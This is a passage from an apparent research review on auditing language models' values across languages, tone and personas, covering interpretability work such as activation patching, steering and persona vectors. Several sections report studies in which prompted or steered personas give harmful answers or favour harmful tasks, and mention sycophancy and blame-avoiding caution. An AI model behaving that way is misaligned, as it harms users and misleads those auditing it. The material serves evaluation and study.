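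The models also tended to shift in similar ways. Each model's pattern across languages and topics had a mean correlation of 0.61 with the average pattern of the other ten. Similar training text could explain this, or a quirk in how the measurement represents passages in a particular language. The result is compatible with the best models' steady yes-or-no votes on Swiss referendums, because the slant of a model's writing can change while its vote stays the same. But the study examined passages written on request, not advice to someone with a decision to make, so it doesn't show how the shift would affect the bakery's owner.

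Observing real conversations still has advantages over matched tests. It shows the responses users receive, it can reveal values that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire, and a developer can repeat it after each release to look for unexpected shifts. An auditor could use the results to decide which matched comparisons to run.

### Survey answers and advice

Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude’s Constitution Have a Culture?*, put the same issues to Claude Sonnet 4 in two forms. The first was 55 questions from the World Values Survey, chosen because countries disagree about them. Claude had to pick the option that best represented its view, and it answered each question five times. The second form turned each question into a request for advice. For example, the survey asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. In the advice version, a father writes that his 19-year-old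 son has just come out as gay and that the family is divided over how to respond.

Claude gave the same survey answer every time on 40 of the 47 questions with more than one usable answer. On 31 of those 47, its answers lay outside the range of the national averages for 90 countries. Pourdavood describes these as positions that no human population holds, but they are less extreme than that sounds, because anyone who picks the end of a scale will usually fall outside a range of averages. For example, Claude gave homosexuality a 10, and the highest national average was 9.02. A country with that average almost certainly has many people who chose 10.

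Another instance of Claude scored each reply on the original survey scale and classified how the advice was presented. In 61.4% of replies, Claude presented several perspectives and leaned towards one, and in 29.8% it gave a clear recommendation. A human who rescored 40 replies differed from the Claude scorer by an average of only 0.175 points.

Pourdavood also added a sentence saying which of 12 countries the user was writing from. This had almost no effect on the scores, which shifted by about 0.11 standard deviations on average. The score stayed the same in 75% of the 545 question-country pairs. When it did change, it moved towards the named country's average 60% of the time. Pourdavood concludes that Claude adapts its rhetoric to the user's country but keeps its values. The evidence supports the claim about values better than the claim about rhetoric, because the mix of balanced and direct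 replies was also much the same for every country. Directness depended far more on the subject. Claude gave a clear recommendation in 80% of replies about gender and family but only 13% of those about moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia.

Two replies can get the same score for a value and still give different advice. A father in Nigeria, where the law punishes homosexuality, needs to think about his gay son's safety in ways that a father in Sweden does not. Claude could tell both men to support their sons and warn only the first about the law, and both replies might get the same score for tolerance. An auditor would want the underlying value to stay the same and the practical recommendations to differ.

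The most useful result for separating style from commitment would be how closely Claude's survey answers predict its advice on each question. Pourdavood doesn't report this, and the scoring would make it hard to calculate. The scorer never gave any advice more than 9 on the ten-point scales, whereas Claude often chose 10 in the survey, so some disagreement would appear even if Claude expressed the same values in both. The advice also doesn't establish which values it is based on, since an adviser who thinks homosexuality is wrong might still urge the father to support his son for the sake of the family.

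Removing the survey instructions showed that a model's willingness to state a view can change without the view changing. When Claude saw only the question, its refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4% of responses. On the 33 questions it answered both with and without the instructions, its answers were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.98. An auditor who counted the extra refusals as neutral answers would wrongly conclude that Claude's views had become more moderate.

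### Stated values and chosen actions

Economists distinguish the preferences people state from those their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) explains that stated preferences often reflect ideals or what sounds good to others, while constraints and trade-offs shape choices. The distinction matters for models because a commitment should show in choices as well as in wording. A model can say that it values both the bakery owner's savings and the owner's happiness without ranking them, but it has to rank them when it decides whether to advise a delighted owner not to sign the lease. Tone may also affect a choice less easily than a statement, because the lease is either signed or unsigned, while friendly wording can blur a warning.

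*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) compared the values seven models stated with the choices they made. It tested 56 values in each of 132 settings, which paired 12 countries with 11 topics such as work and religion. In one task, the model rated its agreement with a value such as loyalty or social power. In the other, it chose between two descriptions of behaviour, one expressing the value and one going against it. The study averaged the answers to eight versions of each prompt.

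They report "substantial misalignment" and give each model an alignment rate, which ranges from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. These figures look alarming, but they are F1 scores, not percentages of matching answers:

F1 = 2b / (2b + m),

where b is the number of cases in which the model rejects a value in both tasks, and m is the number of mismatches. Cases in which the model endorses a value and then acts on it, which are the most common kind, don't count at all. Suppose a model has 15 mismatches in 100 cases. If it rejects the value both times in 10 of the others, its F1 is 20/35, or 0.57. If it does so in only 2 of them, its F1 is 4/19, or 0.21, although it contradicts itself exactly as often.

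The actual mismatch rates were between 14% and 19%. GPT-4o had the fewest mismatches, even though GPT-4o-mini had the better F1 score. The same problem affects the comparison between countries. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, but if it rejected fewer values in the Philippine settings, its F1 score could fall without any increase in mismatches.

A mismatch rate of 14% to 19% is still too high to ignore, but some of it probably comes from flaws in the descriptions of behaviour. One description treats criticising members of one's religious group when one disagrees with them, "rather than showing unwavering support", as a rejection of loyalty, though many loyal people would choose that option. Shen and colleagues had annotators from the relevant cultures check 90 of the descriptions. The annotators judged 88% to be correct, which implies an error rate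 of about 12%, not far below the mismatch rate.

The direction of the mismatches also varied between models. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the behaviour that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly did the reverse, endorsing a value and then choosing against it in 903 of its 1,106 mismatches. Random inconsistency wouldn't normally be so one-sided. Either the models tended to agree more in one format than in the other, or they endorsed values in the abstract that they qualified in particular situations, as a thoughtful person might do with a value such as obedience.

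### Choices with consequences

Picking a described action has no consequences for the model, so it may be closer to another statement than to a real choice. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) makes this objection to most earlier work, including some labeled as revealed preference. The study gave 20 models from ten providers a choice of tasks and then required them to do the ones they chose. All 20 had similar preferences among questions and among tasks from different occupations. This is better evidence of what models choose to do, but a model's preference for one kind of work is little evidence of how much weight it gives to a user's savings.

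The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* instead asks models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to choose between two people, companies or countries at a time, and combines thousands of these choices into a ranking. It presents the results as each model's own preferences. But the choices have no consequences, so by the stricter standard they are stated preferences. The comparisons are also forced. GPT-4o ranked nationalities in this format, but stopped doing so when researchers let it answer "No preference".

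To make the bakery test more realistic, an auditor could have the owner ask for the model's opinion of the plan, then ask it to draft a reply to the landlord and a first-year budget. A model committed to protecting the owner's savings should question the rent in the letter and enter the full amount in the budget, whether the owner writes casually or formally. If it warns the casual writer but then drafts a cheerful acceptance, it did not act on its warning. A single good letter wouldn't prove the commitment, since a model might question the rent to protect itself from blame. To check for this, the auditor could repeat the test with a sound plan. A model concerned mainly with avoiding blame would probably still urge caution, while one concerned with the owner's interests would help them sign.

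## Whether models share concepts across languages internally

Behavioural tests can show that a model answers differently in English and Hindi, but not where in the network the difference arises. The model might use the same concepts of rent and loyalty in every language, or it might have separate English and Hindi versions, each learned from different text. Researchers have studied models' activations to find out which is true, and many of their results fit a three-stage picture.

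### From words to concepts and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in a small model such as Llama-2-7B). Each layer adds an update to the vector, calculated from that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

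In the three-stage picture, the early layers map input words to concepts that all languages share. The middle layers work on those concepts, and the last layers map the result to words in the output language. A model asked in Hindi about the bakery would convert the question into concepts such as rent and sales, conclude that the rent is too high, and only then put the conclusion into Hindi. If the middle layers received exactly the same concepts from an English question, they would reach the same conclusion.

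The two main alternatives to shared concepts are that the model keeps a separate set for each language and that it in effect translates everything into English and back.

### Reading the middle layers as words

The vectors have the same length after every layer, so researchers can apply the final conversion into words early and see which word is most probable at a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used it on Llama-2, whose training data was about 90% English. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" (flower) with the translation left blank. The most probable word was the correct Chinese one at the last layer, but the English word "flower" at middle layers.

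The pattern was similar in all three sizes of the model. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end.

This looks like translation through English, but Wendler and colleagues favour another reading, in which the middle layers hold abstract concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. The logit lens can't easily distinguish the two, because it matches every activation to words in the model's vocabulary, even if the concept belongs to no language. It also only observes activations without changing them, so it can't show whether a word found in a middle layer helps produce the answer.

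### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Activation patching does test what the model uses. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see how the output changes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, applied this to translation in Llama-2-7B. One of their examples works as follows:

1. The source prompt gives five German words with Italian translations, then asks for the Italian for the German word for "book". Left alone, the model should answer "libro".
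2. The target prompt gives five French words with Chinese translations, then asks for the Chinese for the French word for "lemon".
3. The researchers run the source prompt and save the vector of its last token after one particular layer.
4. They run the target prompt, overwrite the vector of its last token after the same layer with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue as usual.
5. They record the answer, then repeat the procedure for each of the other layers.

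| Layer where they swap the vector | Usual answer | What the saved vector carried over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese | Neither the language nor the concept |
| 12 to about 16 | "Limone", "lemon" in Italian | The output language only |
| About 16 to 31 | "Libro", "book" in Italian | The output language and the concept |

The answer "limone" is the most informative because neither prompt asks for it. At those layers, the source vector already specified Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept, and the researchers could change one without the other.

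That still leaves open whether the German and French concepts of a book are the same inside the model. To find out, the researchers changed the vectors at the word being translated instead of at the end of the prompt. They averaged the vectors for "book" from five prompts, each with a different pair of languages. Suppose each vector is the sum of a concept and a language:

vector for "book" in a language = BOOK + language.

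Averaging would then leave BOOK intact and blend only the languages. If each language had its own inseparable version of the concept, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. The averaged vector made the correct Chinese word more likely than a vector from a single prompt did. Averaging several prompts with the same pair of languages brought no such gain. Dumas and colleagues also found that averaging across languages helped in other models, including Llama 3, Mistral and the multilingual Aya 23.

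This is good evidence for shared concepts of books and lemons. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only very simple concepts and none that are specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Many value words lie between simple concepts and language-specific ones. The Hindi "sharm", for example, is harder to match across languages than "lemon" because it has several possible English translations.

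### Breaking activations into features

A single number in a model's activations often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions. A direction is a pattern in the activations, written as a vector, that goes with a concept or trait. The rebuilt activation is

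activation ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …,

where b is a constant, each v is a direction and each f measures how strongly that direction is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few directions, called features, are active at once. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it.

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained probes to detect grammatical concepts such as plural number or past tense in 23 languages. For each concept and language, they picked the 32 features that most affected the probe. Two languages shared up to about 21 of these 32 features, an overlap of 50% when shared features are divided by all distinct features in the two sets. One feature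 was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

Switching off all the features that at least two languages shared cut the probes' accuracy in Llama to 61%, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of them cut it to 64%, so a fairly small set of features accounted for most of the drop. The researchers also changed these features while the model was translating, and this altered the grammar of its output, which is evidence that the model itself uses the features the probes depend on. Grammar is a favourable case for finding shared concepts, though, because a plural noun means much the same thing in Spanish and Russian.

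Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in each language. The overlap was incomplete. Of 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 mattered enough to appear in all three of the researchers' simplified diagrams.

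Anthropic also reports that Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages that a smaller model did. If that trend has continued, current models may share more than the ones in these studies, most of which are small or date from 2024. This sharing doesn't seem unique to Claude. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on different mixtures of languages used nearly identical representations across languages, and that these became specific to one language only in later layers.

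### How far English shapes the shared concepts

Concepts that a model shares across languages may still be closer to one language than to others. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, applied the logit lens to whole sentences instead of single words. As Llama-3.1-70B wrote a French sentence about a boat on a calm lake, its middle layers favoured the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" before the model produced the French ones. The middle layers did not first favour English equivalents for grammatical words such as "du" and "le".

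In Mandarin, where matching spellings can't explain the result, the share of words that did so was 71% for Gemma-2-27b, 69% for Mixtral-8x22B, 55% for Llama and 41% for Aya-23-35B. Aya's developers trained it on 23 languages, while Gemma's developers officially trained theirs only on English. Wider training in other languages therefore seems to reduce reliance on English, although Mixtral and Llama differ by more than their training languages would suggest.

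Schut and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They used directions for 72 words, such as "animal", to push models to write sentences containing those words. Directions calculated from English sentences generally worked best, even compared with directions from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models make key decisions in a space closest to English. A more modest explanation is that the models have seen far more English, so English sentences give a cleaner estimate of a direction shared across languages.

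Some of their other results support the idea that languages share concepts. They blended a model's activations for "the capital of Canada" and its Dutch equivalent, and found that blends of this kind did not significantly reduce accuracy. Their evidence therefore counts against a neutral set of concepts more than against a shared one. An English slant also doesn't explain why a model would give different advice in Hindi. If the model used the same English-shaped concepts in the same way in every language, it should give the same slanted advice in all of them.

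### What training does to the shared concepts

Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, repeated the patching experiment at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM, a small model for mainly European languages. In one example, the model was translating the Estonian word for "skirt" into French. The researchers inserted its average activations for "mill" from other language pairs, and the model wrote "moulin", the French for "mill".

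Patching worked early in training, so the model did not seem to learn separate concepts for each language and merge them later. But languages differed in how well they connected to the shared concepts. Patching improved translation into English the most, followed by Chinese and then Russian, the same order as their shares of the training data. English concepts had no general advantage, since activations from English alone worked no better than an average over other languages when the output was Chinese or Russian.

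The researchers also read the translations and found that some of the apparent gains from averaging in the earlier experiments came from the model translating a different meaning of an ambiguous word. The French "avocat", for example, can mean a lawyer or an avocado. Patching changed the translation from "avocado" to the expected "attorney", because averaging over many languages removes an ambiguity found in only a few. The translation of the Spanish "mañana" changed from "morning" to "tomorrow" in the same way.

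Körner and colleagues tested only nouns, but the same thing could happen to value words. An average over ten languages might keep the part of "sharm" that matches "shame" and lose its positive sense of modesty. The concept would then appear to be shared because averaging had removed the differences between languages.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked in *Double Trouble* whether learning a second language changes a model's English concepts. They trained 40 small models with the same design, some on English alone and the others on English plus one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and German. For each pair of models, they rotated the activations until 3,000 common English words lined up as closely as possible, then compared where the two models placed 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts. A model that had learned a second language might, for example,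 place "wedding dress" nearer to red and further from white.

Two English-only models also differ somewhat because training starts from random numbers. The researchers therefore calculated

excess = difference between a bilingual and an English-only model − average difference between English-only models.

In all 32 comparisons, adding a language moved English concepts by more than chance differences in training did, although some estimates were uncertain. The median excess was 0.18 in the strictest comparison, where both models were trained on the same amount of English but on different documents. The same concept could move towards opposite ends of a contrast depending on which language the researchers added.

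The effect was largest in the middle layers, where the three-stage picture puts the shared concepts. This is compatible with the picture, because the study compares different models, not different languages inside one model. A model trained on English and Chinese could use a single concept of a wedding dress that reflects both Chinese and English weddings. So shared concepts may be a compromise between the languages a model has learned. The models had only 310 million parameters, and most had one extra language. Mukherjee and colleagues did not test whether the differences changed what the models wrote.

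### From concepts to values

Researchers have also found directions for value words that work across languages. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, a model wrote 2,000 stories in five languages, half showing one quality and half its opposite. The researchers calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations for one half from those for the other.

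The researchers then rebuilt the directions without the stories in one language and tested them on those stories. Typically, a story showing the quality scored higher than one showing its opposite more than 99% of the time. A direction learned from English, Russian, Spanish and German stories could therefore be used to detect honesty in a Chinese one. But a model can detect a quality without valuing it, just as a reader can recognise loyalty in a story about gangsters without admiring it.

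To connect values with choices, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese and had them translated into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, making 86,400 items. The dilemmas cover the 12 values that the Chinese government promotes as core socialist values, including harmony, equality, patriotism and the rule of law, and take their topics from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Each dilemma offers one option that upholds a value and one that goes against it.

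The researchers tested four open models and found that a model could answer the same dilemma differently in different languages. Mistral-7B's agreement with the options that upheld the values was 63.6 in Chinese, 88.1 in English and 91.4 in Russian, apparently out of 100. Poor understanding of Chinese could explain much of that gap, since Mistral was trained mainly on English. The two Qwen models, which are stronger in Chinese, were more consistent. Qwen3-8B's average probability of choosing the option that upheld the value was between 61.7% and 62.7% in Chinese, English, Japanese and Russian, although opposite changes on individual dilemmas can cancel out in an average.

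The researchers then calculated a direction for each value. If m₊ is the average activation for the options that uphold the value, and m₋ the average for the options that go against it, the direction is

v = (m₊ − m₋) / ‖m₊ − m₋‖,

where the double bars mean the length of the vector. During an answer, they added a multiple of v to the activations in the layers where the two averages were furthest apart. Directions calculated from the Chinese dilemmas increased agreement with the values in all five other languages. Earlier in 2026, Sauter and Schirmer had called it an open question whether a moral direction taken from English text would work in another language. This result suggests that such transfer is possible, at least from Chinese and in fairly small models.

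Xu and colleagues describe this as partial sharing, which is a fair reading, but it isn't clear what the languages share. The option that goes against the value usually puts short-term or personal gain first. A direction calculated from such pairs might therefore represent unselfishness, or generally approved conduct, rather than loyalty or harmony in particular. *Value Entanglement* (2026) describes a related problem, in which some models conflate moral, grammatical and economic value.

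That study also tested its moral direction on separate examples that people had rated, and its economic direction on objects with known prices. The readings followed the ratings and prices, but not attributes unrelated to value. A direction for harmony should pass the same kind of check in every language, responding to harmony but not to unselfishness in general.

### The same concept with a different weight

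Different answers and transferable directions are compatible, because having a concept is different from giving it a particular weight. Suppose someone asks whether to report a friend who has padded an expense claim. Loyalty favours protecting the friend, and honesty favours reporting them. As a simplification, let the model's choice depend on how strongly the case activates each concept:

log-odds of protecting the friend = a × loyalty − b × honesty,

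where the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of protecting the friend divided by the chance of reporting them. The weights a and b can depend on the language, but the concepts are the same in both. Let the case activate each concept at a strength of 2, and let steering raise loyalty to 3.

| Language | Weight on loyalty (a) | Weight on honesty (b) | Chance of protecting the friend | Chance after steering |
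|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 88% |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 1 | 27% | 38% |

Steering towards loyalty works in both languages, as it did for Xu and colleagues. But the model gives opposite advice in the two languages both before and after steering, because it weighs loyalty against honesty differently in each. Successful transfer shows only that the model gives loyalty a positive weight in both languages.

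A similar gap appears within a single language. In a review of earlier work, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can read moral categories from models' middle layers, and that models' concrete judgments can depart from their abstract principles. A model can represent fairness clearly and still give it little weight in a particular decision.

Weighing a concept differently in each language is only one possible explanation for different advice. The Hindi wording might activate loyalty more strongly than the English wording does, even if the model weighs loyalty equally in both. It might also activate something extra, such as a duty to family. Or the last layers could turn the same decision into a firm "report them" in one language and a vague suggestion in the other.

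### Measuring how the model uses a value

Steering provides some evidence that a model meets Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, because changing the representation changes the answer. But steering a model towards loyalty doesn't show how much weight it gives loyalty without steering.

An auditor could measure that weight by varying the stakes. The friend might have padded the claim by £50, £500 or £5,000, in pounds in both languages. For each language, the auditor would find the amount at which the model is as likely to advise protecting the friend as reporting them. If that amount is £2,000 in English and £200 in Hindi, then in English the model tolerates ten times as much dishonesty for a friend's sake. Xu and colleagues can't calculate such a figure from choices between two fixed options, which don't show how much the stakes would have to change before the model changed its choice.

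To find out where the difference arises, the auditor would first check that loyalty and dishonesty are equally active in the middle layers for both versions of the case. The auditor would then add the same small amount of loyalty in each language and measure how far the log-odds move. In the example above, they would move by 1 in English and 0.5 in Hindi, which are the two weights.

A direction taken from English might fit Hindi poorly, and the weaker effect would then look like a lower weight. To guard against this, the auditor should calculate the direction separately in each language and test each in both. Random directions of the same size should have little effect.

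The auditor could also check this by patching, which here means copying the activations at the end of the English question into the Hindi one at a middle layer, and see which advice the model gives. If the model now gives its English advice in Hindi, the difference arose at or before that layer. If it still gives its Hindi advice, the later layers are probably responsible, unless the copied vector did not yet contain the information that determines the advice. Patching a whole dilemma is harder than patching "lemon" because the model can still use the other words of the Hindi question, so the auditor would need to repeat the test at several layers and positions.

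If loyalty is equally active in both languages but the same push has half the effect in Hindi, whichever direction the auditor uses, the model probably shares the concept and gives it less weight in Hindi. If loyalty is less active in Hindi even before the push, the auditor should first check the translation and how well the model understands the Hindi question.

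## Whether tone and values are separate inside the model

A developer may want to make a chatbot's tone friendlier without changing its advice. Training on warmer replies has sometimes changed both, but researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether the two had to change together. With access to the model's activations, they can look for a direction that represents tone and another that represents a value, measure how much the two overlap, and test whether changing one also changes the other.

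### Directions and the angles between them

Researchers can calculate a tone direction by subtracting one average activation from another, the same method used for the value directions that carried over from Chinese to other languages. For casual tone, they run a model on many pairs of texts that say the same thing, one casual and one formal, and subtract the formal average from the casual one. For a persona, they subtract the average for ordinary replies from the average for replies in character.

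Random differences between the texts, such as their subject, tend to cancel out, but any systematic difference between the groups remains. For example, if the casual texts also contain more praise, the resulting direction partly represents praise.

The usual measure of overlap between two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Its square is the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, so a cosine of 0.5 means 25% and a cosine of 0.08 means 0.6%.

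In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 4,096 coordinates, a common size in small models, the average absolute cosine between two random vectors is about √(2 / (π × 4,096)), or 0.012. A measured cosine of 0.08 is small, but it is more than six times the average for random vectors.

However, real activations are not random, which can make the comparison badly misleading. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that a single coordinate accounts for 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B. Vectors that share one very large coordinate point in almost the same direction, whatever their other coordinates. For example, (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99. Among random directions that vary as real activations do, 5% of pairs had a cosine above 0.995 in Qwen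 and above 0.90 in Llama. A cosine of 0.9 between tone and honesty in Llama could therefore be due to chance.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation reduces the problem, though it can also shrink real differences. A low overlap can mislead too. At the last token before OLMo-3 starts its answer, directions known to be moral overlapped with each other by 0.40 to 0.47, while one random direction in twenty exceeded 0.56. Because the measurement can't distinguish known moral directions from random ones there, a low overlap at that token doesn't show that another direction lacks moral content. An auditor therefore needs both realistic random directions and a positive control before interpreting an overlap.

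### An assistant's voice and the moral subspace

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, computed a direction for the assistant's voice in OLMo-3-7B by comparing texts in that voice with matched texts in a neutral one. A probe identified the voice with up to about 94% accuracy. The voice's direction is nearly perpendicular to the directions for individual moral foundations (broad concerns such as care and fairness), with an average absolute cosine of 0.076 before the model was trained as an assistant and 0.085 afterwards.

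These figures suggest that voice and morality are separate, but another measurement from the same model suggests that they overlap. It compares the voice direction with a moral subspace, which contains every combination of three moral directions. The overlap, defined as the length of the voice direction's projection onto the subspace divided by the direction's full length, was 0.51. Only 5% of realistic random directions exceeded about 0.27, and the three moral directions, each measured against the other two, scored between 0.52 and 0.64. By this measure, the assistant's voice overlaps with morality almost as much as one kind of moral text does with the others.

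Both results can be true because a direction can be nearly at right angles to each of several others and still lie within the space they span. For example, two arrows on a sheet of paper might point 10 degrees apart, with a third on the same sheet at right angles to the line midway between them. The third arrow has a cosine of 0.087 with one and −0.087 with the other, yet it lies in the plane they span.

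That can't be the whole explanation here, because the three moral directions are not close enough together. If the small cosines had been with those three, an average of 0.085 would allow an overlap of at most about 0.33. But the small cosines are with the moral foundation directions, whereas the subspace comes from three collections of texts (stories about everyday actions, fables, and statements about ordinary conduct). The voice must share something with those texts that the foundation directions mostly don't capture. It could be moral content or something like a considerate way of writing about people. So whether the voice looks separate from morality depends on which moral directions the auditor compares it with.

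### Tone and the representation of good and bad news

In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked whether tone changes how a model represents sentiment, meaning whether a text is positive or negative. They had GPT-4o write texts about 221 everyday events, such as a restaurant moving a reservation. Each event has a good and a bad outcome, and each outcome has one version for each of four tones (formal, casual, enthusiastic and restrained) and each of four audiences (specialists, the general public, children and peers), giving 3,536 texts. For each event and each tone or audience, the researchers subtracted the model's activations for the bad outcome from those for the good one.

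This difference, averaged over new events, pointed in almost the same direction as the average from the training events, with median cosines between 0.95 and 0.98 in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, so the models have a stable direction for sentiment. But in individual pairs of texts, that direction accounted for only 17% to 30% of the difference's squared length.

Some of what remained depended on tone and audience in a regular way. For events they had not used before, the researchers could identify the tone or audience of a pair of texts from the remainder more often than shuffled labels would allow. The patterns were also simple, since two dimensions captured 90% to 95% of the average variation among the four tones or the four audiences. Erasing the tone patterns removed about half of the measurable tone structure, whereas erasing random patterns of the same size removed almost none. A model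 thus represents "this went badly" partly in the same way every time and partly in a way that depends on the text's tone and audience.

The researchers then steered Llama by asking it for a sentence in one tone, such as formal, while adding the direction for another, such as casual. In blind comparisons, GPT-4o chose the steered sentence as the better match for the new tone 92.8% of the time. The good or bad outcome stayed the same in 150 of 152 steered sentences.

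This result is encouraging for a developer who wants to adjust tone alone, but the design made success more likely. Before steering, Du and colleagues removed the part of the tone direction that overlapped with sentiment, and the prompt specified which outcome to describe. The experiment shows that developers can build a tone control that leaves sentiment mostly unchanged, but not that ordinary changes of tone do the same. Preserving an outcome stated in the prompt is also easier than preserving a judgment the model has to make itself, such as whether the bakery's rent is too high.

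### Characters that change more than tone

In 2025, Anthropic's work on persona vectors turned this kind of subtraction into a general procedure for character traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait, from which it produces two groups of replies to compare, one showing the trait and one not. Subtracting the resulting vector from the model's activations while it writes weakens the trait. Tracking activations along the vector can reveal a shift in character, including one that fine-tuning introduced by accident.

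This gives auditors another way to monitor traits such as sycophancy, which affect both tone and judgment. But if the sycophantic examples used to find the vector are both gushing and wrong, the vector will combine the two qualities. Subtracting it might correct the advice, make the tone less effusive, or do both.

A clear direction may also have little effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, applied the procedure to 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, ranging from double spacing to deception. The distance between the two groups of activations did not predict how well steering worked (correlation −0.045). Steering also made replies much less relevant than prompting did. Their average relevance was 44 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 80 when the researchers simply prompted for the behaviour.

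Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked at whole characters instead of single traits. They had three open models play 275 roles, including editor, jester and leviathan, and averaged the activations for each role. They then calculated

assistant axis = average activation as the ordinary assistant − average activation over the roles.

Steering away from the assistant changed several things together. Qwen 3 32B normally named Alibaba as its developer when asked to act as an economist and say where it came from. With some steering, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace instead. Strong steering shifted Llama and Gemma into mystical, theatrical prose. Without steering, prompts that assigned the models a character likely to comply with harmful requests produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering towards the assistant made such answers less likely.

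A model's position on the axis can also change without anyone steering it. In simulated conversations about coding or writing, the models stayed close to their usual character, but they drifted away when users disclosed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. Lu and colleagues limited the drift by raising activations to a typical value on the axis whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful answers to the character prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

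The assistant axis therefore affects style, claimed identity and willingness to cause harm. The 275 roles differ from the assistant in all three respects, so the subtraction would combine them even if the model stored them separately. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers, which suggests that the three can vary separately.

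### The same direction under different personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a model's values changed with its persona while the direction for its preferences stayed the same. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a model's values are stable just because such a direction stays the same across personas.

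In one experiment, researchers repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks and let the model choose which to do. They calculated a score for each task from these choices, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations. The probe's weights form a preference direction. Its predictions for new tasks correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. In Gemma, adding the direction to the activations for one task's words and subtracting it from those for the other's could move the chance of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

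The researchers then prompted Gemma to adopt other personas, one of them evil. The evil persona's preferences had a slightly negative correlation with the ordinary assistant's (−0.15). A probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have predicted the evil persona's preferences about as badly, but its predictions had a weak positive correlation with them (+0.24). In a separate comparison, 500 harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than harmless versions when Gemma was the assistant and 1.15 points higher when it was evil.

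Steering along the same direction also controlled the choices of all six personas it was tested on, moving the chance of picking a task from about 5% to 95% on average. In open-ended conversation, steering seemed to make the evil persona more evil and the contrarian one more contrarian. The direction appears to represent whatever the current character favours. An auditor who wants to know the model's values would have to check which tasks score highly on it under each persona.

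The finding may not hold for all models or all personas. Steering with the direction had no comparable effect in Qwen, and a probe trained on the ordinary Qwen gave almost no information about a version fine-tuned to be sadistic. A persona trained into a model's weights may work differently from one set by a prompt, and personas' preferences may be more separate in larger models.

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) show in *Persona Perspectives* that a prompted viewpoint can also change the angles between directions. They told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican", and calculated directions for 33 pairs of opposites in each condition. The cosine between "liberal" and "good" was 0.39 for the liberal persona and −0.47 for the conservative one. With no system prompt it was close to zero, so an auditor who measured the angle only in that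 condition would have concluded that political identity and approval were separate.

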